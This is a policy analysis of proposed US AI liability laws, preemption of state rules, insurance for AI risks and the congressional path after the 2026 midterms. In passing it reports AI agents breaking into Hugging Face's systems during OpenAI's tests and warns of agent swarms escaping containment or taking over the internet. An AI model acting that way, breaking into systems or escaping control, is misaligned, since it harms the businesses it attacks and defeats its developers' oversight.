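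The losses were also concentrated in companies that the liability bills would rarely affect. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia fell 17 and 9 percent, and Nebius, which rents out computing power, fell 15 percent. A family had sued Alphabet's subsidiary Google over its Gemini model that same week, but Alphabet fell only 2.2 percent. Microsoft, a defendant in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, fell 3.6 percent. If investors had mainly feared damages awards, Alphabet and Microsoft should have been among the hardest hit, although both are so large that even a big award would barely affect their profits. Anthropic had not yet gone public, so it had no share price.

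The Reuters market report in The Straits Times did not mention liability. Some investors may still have had it in mind, since Trahan's draft had been public for four weeks. Liability could also hurt chipmakers indirectly, if AI companies released fewer models and needed fewer chips. But no one can separate such a small effect from everything else that happened that day.

### What AI companies have asked for

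In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic proposed that federal law require developers of the most capable models to test them for catastrophic risks, hire independent evaluators and publish the results. Anthropic (2026) wrote that following these rules should not in itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. It also wanted Congress to leave common-law claims alone. A developer could therefore pass every required evaluation and still lose a negligence suit.

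The framework's obligations would not give victims a new right to sue. A government agency would enforce them, partly through civil penalties that rise with a company's global revenue. Developers would have to publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months, and a plaintiff could use it to show that the developer had foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Reports on serious incidents would be less useful to victims. Those would go to the government within 15 days and be exempt from public-records laws, so a company could not use them to find out whose AI agent had broken into its systems.

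On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended it in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its threshold for catastrophic risk, which critics called too high, "does not absolve companies of liability". If he is right, people could still sue for damages under state law much as they can now.

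According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model, but the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said this would probably make such an order harder to get than it is now. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's network, the hospital could sue for damages in state court, but it probably could not have the model suspended on the ground that the next incident might be catastrophic.

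The draft could also weaken damages suits indirectly, because it would displace state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, though not child-safety laws. Courts often accept the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, so plaintiffs would lose some of the standards they could hold developers to. The new federal rules might replace those standards, but Hashim objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Cimino has promised to revise the preemption wording.

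Anthropic's Claude.ai terms cap its total liability at $100 or the fees paid in the last 12 months, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. A customer paying $20 a month whose agent sent $5,000 to the wrong account could recover at most $240 under the cap. The cap applies only as far as the law permits, and courts often refuse to enforce such limits when a company was grossly negligent. The cap is also worded to cover "any third party", but a contract does not normally bind someone who never agreed to it.

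Anthropic can support keeping state tort law while its contracts cap its liability to customers, which makes that law less useful to them. Other software companies use similar caps. The AI LEAD Act would void any that limit liability unreasonably.

OpenAI published its own plan for federal law on 2 June, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). But a company can support safety rules without accepting any particular standard of liability, and OpenAI's reply to Hawley's hearing in September did not address liability. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI had proposed "liability protections" for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the government, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models.

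Altman's more recent remarks are about how fast to develop AI, not about a legal standard. In September he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as Boak reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). If the Hawley-Murphy bill became law, lawyers suing OpenAI for recklessness could still quote him to a jury.

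Google and Meta opposed liability for developers in 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and let the state attorney general sue those that did not. Meta objected that it would hold model developers responsible for parts of the industry they do not control. OpenAI and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had asked legislators to remove provisions allowing enforcement before any harm occurred, and instead hold companies liable for actual catastrophes. These positions predate AI agents that break into other companies, so they are only a rough guide to how the same companies would respond to Trahan's draft.

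Microsoft and Google already accept some liability by contract. Since 2023, both have offered to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over what their AI tools produce. These offers don't protect outsiders, such as someone whose servers an AI agent has damaged.

Meta's complaint about control is most persuasive for open models. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability could reduce open-source development. He also thinks it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that had to pay for mistakes by a travel company's booking agent might prefer to sell bookings itself, since it could then control how the agent was used and keep the profits. That could make agents safer, but the travel company would then be competing with its own supplier.

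### The RISE Act's safe harbor

In June 2025, Senator Lummis proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. Its safe harbor would cover errors that an AI model makes while a licensed professional is using it to serve a client.

A developer would have to publish a model card and the specification that sets out how the model should behave. It could withhold trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limits and the ways it fails. All of these documents would have to be updated within 30 days of the developer releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. The protection would not cover recklessness, deliberate misconduct or fraud.

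Because of that exception, the bill would in effect replace negligence with recklessness as the standard for one group of cases. Suppose an AI system for reading scans often misses tumors in patients under 30. If the developer has disclosed this and a radiologist relies on the system for a 25-year-old anyway, the radiologist is probably liable. That seems fair, because she had the information and could have checked the scan herself. But if the developer never found the problem because it tested the system carelessly, the patient could sue the developer only if the carelessness amounted to recklessness. If it didn't, and the radiologist had acted reasonably, nobody would have to compensate the patient.

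Supporters can point out that the law already treats prescription drugs somewhat like this. In most states, a manufacturer that properly warns doctors about a drug's risks does not have to warn each patient. But a patient can often still sue over a badly made drug, and in some states over a badly designed one. The RISE Act would also protect developers from design claims.

The bill's disclosure rules are its most useful part, and Congress could adopt them without the immunity. Lummis would presumably reply that developers will not describe their products' weaknesses candidly if plaintiffs can use the descriptions against them. That concern has some merit, because a published list of known failures would be valuable evidence in a negligence suit. But Anthropic's framework shows that at least one large developer is willing to support mandatory disclosure without getting immunity in exchange.

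The RISE Act would not affect most of the cases behind the Democrats' plans. No licensed professional was using ChatGPT to treat Adam Raine, or using OpenAI's agents to serve a client when the agents entered Hugging Face. Congress could therefore pass the RISE Act alongside Trahan's draft without much conflict, unless it extended the RISE Act's protection to other uses of AI. Lummis is leaving the Senate in January, so the RISE Act would need a new sponsor.

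### What insurers will cover

People harmed by an AI developer gain little from a right to sue if the developer has no money. Kahn noted in October that Character.AI, whose parent company settled with Megan Garcia and four other families in January, had filed for bankruptcy. When a company is bankrupt, its liability insurance may be the only source of money for the people it has harmed.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when the business injures someone or damages their property. Many insurers use standard wording drafted by a unit of the data company Verisk, which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for any injury or damage arising from generative AI, while a narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R.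 Berkley wrote a broader "absolute" exclusion for claims involving almost any use of AI, to be used in policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors.

These exclusions could matter more to companies that deploy AI than to OpenAI or Google. A hotel might assume that its general insurance policy covers damage its AI booking agent does to a supplier's records, and learn otherwise only after an accident.

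Insurers worry more about one mistake that produces thousands of claims at once than about a single large loss. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses. Car insurance works because one driver's crash does not make other drivers crash, but if thousands of businesses run agents built on the same model, a flaw in that model can harm all of them in the same week.

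No insurer sells nearly enough cover for the largest risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. According to Boak, Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than 1 percent of a $100 billion disaster.

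Specialist insurers have started to sell cover for smaller AI losses. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected and causes a loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. The audits matter because insurers have few past claims to help them estimate how often agents go wrong.

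In principle, insurance could make developers more careful even when they have little money of their own. Take the developer in the earlier example, whose hacking agent has a 10 percent chance of escaping and doing $50 million of damage, or 4 percent with better containment. Under strict liability, an insurer covering the full loss would have to charge at least

without containment: 0.10 × $50 million = $5 million

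with containment: 0.04 × $50 million = $2 million

The containment costs $2 million and cuts the premium by $3 million, so the developer buys it. An insured startup with only $10 million in assets would buy it too, though it would have no financial reason to if it were uninsured. But the law has to require the startup to carry $50 million of cover, because otherwise it can save money by going without. The AI LEAD Act contains no such requirement. The insurer also has to be able to tell good containment from bad, because developers have no financial reason to spend the $2 million if they are all charged the same premium.

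The choice of legal standard affects what insurers can cover. They routinely cover negligence, and they can cover strict liability if they can estimate the risk. California law forbids them from covering punitive damages or harm that the policyholder caused willfully. Companies generally cannot insure against criminal fines, and an executive sentenced to prison would have to serve the time regardless of insurance. The criminal penalties in the Hawley-Murphy bill would therefore keep their deterrent effect however much insurance a developer bought.

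Insurers could also become plaintiffs. If an AI agent breaks into a company, the company's cyber insurance may pay for investigators and new servers. The insurer can then normally take over the company's claim and sue whoever caused the loss. Hugging Face may not want to sue a business partner, but an insurer would have less reason to hold back. The insurer would face the same obstacles as the victim, including the economic loss rule, so such suits are unlikely to be common under current law. A federal claim that covered the cost of responding to a break-in would make them much more attractive.

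### The administration's case for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. In September, Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reported.

Bessent explained his reasoning in a CNBC interview on 21 September, described in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). He complained that AI companies were warning of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield", which would let them keep the profits from AI and leave the public with the risk. He thought the companies should be responsible for their own conduct, since they "can slow down any time they want to". He also held OpenAI's management responsible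 for the Hugging Face breach, so he evidently thinks a company is responsible even when its agents act without instructions.

The companies probably had not asked for what Bessent described. According to Pringle, Amodei used a September essay to seek government help in coordinating safety standards and making them binding, and Altman also wanted governments to put guardrails around AI. Later that month, Hawley accused AI executives of wanting an exemption from antitrust law, which may be what Bessent meant. Such an exemption would let competitors agree to slow down, but it would not stop an injured person from suing them. OpenAI's 2025 request for liability protections fits Bessent's complaint better, though it was a year and a half old.

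Relying on existing law suits the Trump administration, which does not want to regulate, because it requires no new agency and lets companies release models without asking permission. President Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Bessent's argument is a good one against immunity for AI companies but a weak one against clarifying the law, because existing law may not make creators liable when nobody was careless. If he wants creators to be liable for whatever they build, he needs something like Trahan's draft, which would fill that gap.

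On 9 October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's visa and police incidents by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". The task force said it would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. Kahn called this the closest the administration had come to a mandate, because its earlier requests to AI companies had all been officially voluntary.

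Taken literally, "any and all harm" is stricter than negligence law because it makes no exception for careful developers. But the task force named no penalty, and the incidents did not show whether it would hold developers to that standard. According to Kahn, the visa applications were incomplete and the police marked the tip as spam, so Anthropic had little damage to repair.

In March, the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation. According to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*, it advised Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits, and not to hold developers responsible when somebody else misuses their tools. People who want to limit liability argue that AI would otherwise become too expensive to build in the United States. They say development might then move to countries with weaker rules, leaving Americans with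 less carefully supervised AI.

The March framework and Bessent's statements agree about accidents in a developer's own tests. In OpenAI's case, no third party misused the agents, and a suit by Hugging Face would concern one identifiable breach. The two positions conflict when a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital and it obeys. Under the framework, only the criminal should be liable. Taken literally, Bessent's statement to Congress means the developer should be liable too.

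The same disagreement would arise over each of the main bills. The version of the Hawley-Murphy bill that requires reasonable safeguards against hacking would conflict with the framework because it would sometimes make developers pay for what a criminal did with their agent. Hawley's original outline, which has separate penalties for reckless users, fits the framework better. Trahan's draft might be compatible with the framework on misuse if it exempted developers whose customers deliberately caused the harm, but the White House would probably still call strict liability open-ended.

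Some Republicans in Congress want more liability than the White House does. Senator Marsha Blackburn released her draft, which includes a duty of care for developers and deployers, two days before the White House framework. The draft would also create a private right to sue and repeal Section 230 after two years, according to *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Manatt. Manatt thought the draft was unlikely to advance as written but expected parts of it to return in narrower bills, because its approach to liability has support in both parties. The framework is only advice to Congress, so it would not prevent Trump from signing such a bill.

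## State laws and the route through Congress

From January 2027 Democrats can pass a liability bill in the House on their own, but they will usually need some Republican votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto the bill. Their most likely offer in return for those votes is preemption, because many Republicans and AI companies want a federal law to override state AI laws. Depending on how Congress writes it, preemption could preserve all of injured people's existing claims or eliminate most of them.

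### Committees and their chairs

A new bill goes to one or more committees, and the chair of each decides whether to hold a hearing or a vote on it. In the House, Judiciary handles the courts and criminal law, while Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection and much of technology policy. The FRONTIER Act, Trahan and Obernolte's safety bill, went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, but a bill that created a new right to sue AI companies would probably also go to Judiciary, whose chair could hold it up.

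The Senate Judiciary Committee received the AI LEAD Act and would normally handle a change to the federal hacking law. The Commerce Committee could also handle AI liability legislation, because it handled major product liability bills in the 1980s and 1990s.

Democrats usually give a committee chair to the most senior member who wants it. Maria Cantwell of Washington chaired Senate Commerce until January 2025, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) noted she might return. On Senate Judiciary, Durbin is retiring and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island is next in seniority. House Democrats chose Jamie Raskin of Maryland as their senior member on Judiciary and Frank Pallone of New Jersey on Energy and Commerce at the start of the outgoing Congress, so both will probably become chairs if they want to. Lofgren is seeking the Science chair.

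Senate Democrats are also debating how to act on AI quickly, and one senator has proposed a select committee, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Select committees can draw on members with different expertise, but many can only investigate and recommend. Unless the Senate let this one send bills to the floor, a liability bill would still have to go through the Judiciary or Commerce Committee.

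### How many Republicans each step needs

Before the election, Democrats held 47 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them, and they had won 215 House seats in 2024. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported that the Associated Press's early count showed them flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats. That would give them at least 54 senators and about 240 representatives if they lost none of their own seats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote on the same day that they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

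| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed with 54 senators and 240 representatives | Republicans needed with 56 senators and 261 representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 50 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 13 | 11 |

These figures assume that every member votes and that no Democrat votes no.

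The 60-vote step exists because Senate rules let a minority keep a debate going indefinitely. Certain budget bills are exempt, but their provisions have to concern spending or revenue. A rule about who can sue an AI company is unlikely to qualify.

Finding four to six Republican senators for a liability bill looks possible. Hawley would probably support one that resembled his own. Hashim expects the scale of the defeat to make Republicans more willing to defy Trump. He also thinks members of Congress will fear the AI industry's campaign groups less because the candidates those groups backed did badly. He predicts that a safety bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027. But he says only that strict liability for developers "may even be on the table", so his forecast is much more encouraging for supporters of safety testing than for supporters of Trahan's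 draft.

### The veto

Overriding a veto is much harder, because a quarter or more of the Senate's remaining Republicans would have to vote against their own president. But Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong AI bill, because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers he blames for the defeat, and because AI companies may tone down their opposition to avoid upsetting the new Congress. Hashim was speculating the morning after the election, and Trump had spent the autumn dismissing calls for mandatory rules.

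Democrats could also add liability rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, an option that Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, raised with Reuters. The usual candidates are the defense authorization bill and the bills that fund the government. Trump could still veto the whole bill, but he would have to explain blocking soldiers' pay or closing federal offices. In December 2020 he vetoed the defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans voted for the bill because they wanted it for other reasons.

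A measure attached to such a bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate, and the leaders who negotiate the final text tend to drop anything that might keep the bill from passing. In late 2025 Republicans tried and failed to use the defense bill to block state AI laws. A short provision, such as one letting victims of AI agents sue under the hacking law, would have a better chance than a complete liability code like the AI LEAD Act.

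Mills also thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate," he told Reuters. In an October Reuters poll, most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, which is some evidence for his view.

But a crisis would not necessarily lead Congress to expand liability. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a new law capped the airlines' liability at their insurance coverage and set up a public fund for victims. Congress feared that lawsuits would bankrupt the airlines. If an AI agent caused $100 billion of damage, the developer's allies could make a similar case for a cap.

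### Hearings and demands for documents

Committees can investigate AI companies without passing a law. In October, Lofgren and other senior Democrats on House committees wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok chatbot. They asked the companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools took actions the designers did not intend.

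The companies could ignore that letter because Democrats were in the minority. From January, the chairs can back a similar request with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has called for AI executives to testify under oath. A company that refused could face a contempt vote, but the Trump administration's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

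A committee's work could help people who want to sue, though the committee cannot award damages itself. If it published the companies' lists of incidents, victims who had not noticed the harm might learn of it and who caused it. Any internal warnings it obtained would be evidence of what a company knew, so the companies' lawyers will probably ask the committees to keep the answers confidential.

### Minimums and maximums

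Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject, set a maximum standard that displaces stricter state laws, or set a minimum standard that states may exceed.

If Hawley's recklessness standard were a federal minimum, someone harmed by a company that was careless but not reckless could still sue under state negligence law, but they would get no compensation if it were a maximum.

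Republican leaders have mostly asked for preemption to make the rules uniform, not to protect companies from injured users. Ted Cruz of Texas, the outgoing Senate Commerce chair, wants a federal standard to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, has also supported preemption. But conservatives disagree about it, and Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If Democrats offered preemption to win over Cruz, they could lose other Republicans and members of their own party.

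The election makes a broad ban on state AI laws unlikely. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concluded that the result had upended Republican plans for such a ban. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A broad ban could affect liability because judges' decisions can count as regulation. According to Senate Commerce Committee material, barring states from "regulating" AI would also stop product liability claims and wrongful-death suits, including when an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian or a medical system missed a disease.

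### The June draft

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, was a narrower attempt at this bargain. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that AI's risks cross state lines and that a law would survive changes of government only if both parties wrote it.

For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. It would also have replaced the main state laws on frontier safety, in California, New York and Illinois, with similar federal requirements that state attorneys general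 could help enforce.

The draft preserved common-law remedies, "including product liability claims", so the Raines' suit against OpenAI could have continued. It also preserved state laws on how companies deploy AI. DLA Piper's *US Federal* gave laws on companion chatbots as an example. New state statutes on liability were less secure. If a legislature had passed the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill, a developer could have argued that it regulated model development rather than deployment.

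Other House Democrats rejected the draft on the day of its release. The Democratic House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, led by Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said members had to build a consensus first, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

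Neither statement named preemption, but Trahan's critics had been attacking it even before the draft came out. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed the draft because of its preemption. The AFL-CIO and the ACLU influence many Democrats, which makes it hard for the party to accept preemption even when the text protects lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass the draft as written but called a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers "an excellent first step".

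Lieu also said the commission would give Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, its own framework by the end of 2026. If that framework covers liability, it could compete with Trahan's draft before either becomes a bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored in July, would preempt less state law. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still pass laws protecting minors from AI, laws on how businesses use it, and general laws that do not target AI developers. However, Section 9 has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have lasted three years.

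The sponsors apparently intended the clause to apply to existing state laws, although the word "new" might suggest that states could keep them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the existing California, New York and Illinois frontier-safety laws as targets of the clause.

Section 9 also does not mention common-law claims. It bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" in the three areas, and the Supreme Court has sometimes treated tort duties as requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a federal ban on additional state requirements for medical devices blocked a patient's suit over a burst catheter. If a developer's tests showed that its model could shut down a power grid, the developer told nobody, and the model later shut one down, the developer could argue that a suit for failure to warn would impose a disclosure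 requirement on it. The victims could best answer that negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI developers. They would probably win, but the sponsors could prevent the dispute by addressing common-law claims in the bill.

The main penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, would go to the government. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could sue for them. Someone harmed by a developer's violation would still need a claim under other law.

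The bill does shield one group from lawsuits, the licensed auditors that the largest developers would have to hire to assess their models. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor would be immune from any claim for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

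Few firms might agree to audit AI developers without some protection from lawsuits, since a disaster that costs a developer $1 billion could easily bankrupt its auditor. But under the immunity, an auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous model would owe the model's victims nothing, and a business that lost only money could not sue even a dishonest auditor. The developer would not be immune, so Trahan's liability draft could still apply to it.

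The audits could also help people suing the developer. The developer would have to publish a version of each assessment and keep the full report and supporting material for at least five years. Plaintiffs could request these records in discovery.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsors the bill, called it imperfect but said the country needed one that could get "signed into law", according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the auditing market would take years to develop, while the preemption clause would leave a serious gap in oversight. Subramanyam's argument was stronger under a Republican Congress. Democrats will now control which bills reach the floor, so they can ask for more in exchange for agreeing to preempt state law.

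### Cantwell's framework and Blackburn's draft

Cantwell published six principles for AI regulation on 7 October. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write safety standards for the most capable models, and developers could not release those models until an independent audit confirmed they met the standards. There is no bill text yet. An aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal and that negotiations would settle the details. Roll Call reported no position from Cantwell on private lawsuits or preemption, so both are still open to negotiation.

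Federal safety standards can block some lawsuits even if Congress tries to preserve the right to sue. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a car without an airbag sued its manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that her suit would undermine federal rules that deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. It blocked the suit even though, under the statute, meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. An AI company could make the same argument if the standards let it choose between safeguards. Cantwell could reduce this risk by having Congress declare the standards a minimum.

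A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, is clearer on lawsuits. It would impose a duty of care on developers and let people sue. It also appears to include some preemption of state laws, since its full title refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". Blackburn had not introduced the draft when Manatt reviewed it. Democrats are unlikely to adopt a bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, but they could still borrow its combination of liability and preemption, which resembles the bargain they may have to make.

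### State rules on liability

States have already settled a few questions that Congress is considering. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the gym whose booking system an AI agent allegedly hacked were in California, the agent's developer could not use that defense, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the hack, or that someone else was at fault.

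AB 316 therefore removes an excuse without making a careful developer liable. If Trahan wants only to make clear that companies can be responsible for what their systems do, as her aide's description suggests, Congress could copy this rule in a paragraph. Such a law would be much easier to pass than strict liability, but it would not help a victim when nobody was careless. Utah's narrower rule stops a business accused of breaking certain consumer-protection laws from blaming generative AI.

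California's companion-chatbot law lets injured people sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney fees. But only the state attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, the state's frontier-safety law.

A federal maximum could take many forms. In the table, it means that states cannot impose any duty or liability for AI harm beyond the federal rule.

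| State rule | Federal minimum | Federal maximum | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability law | Survives | Falls where it is stricter than the federal rule | Probably survives |
| California's and Utah's bans on blaming the AI | Survive | Fall if the federal rule allows that defense | Survive |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Survives | Falls where it is stricter, unless Congress exempts it | Survives |
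| California's SB 53 | Survives | Falls where it is stricter | Mostly falls |

Although AB 316 targets AI, it would survive the FRONTIER Act because it does not require anyone to disclose, audit or report anything. Some parts of SB 53 would also survive, such as its whistleblower protections.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot overturn a state law by itself, so the laws remain in force unless a judge blocks them or Congress overrides them.

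Democrats could offer to preempt state laws like California's SB 53 in exchange for Republican support for a federal right to sue. Injured people cannot enforce SB 53, so they would mainly lose the disclosures it requires, which a federal law could require instead. A federal limit on the liability states can impose would hurt them far more, because someone harmed by a careless developer in California could lose a negligence claim that is available today. Whether they gained anything in return would depend on the federal standard.
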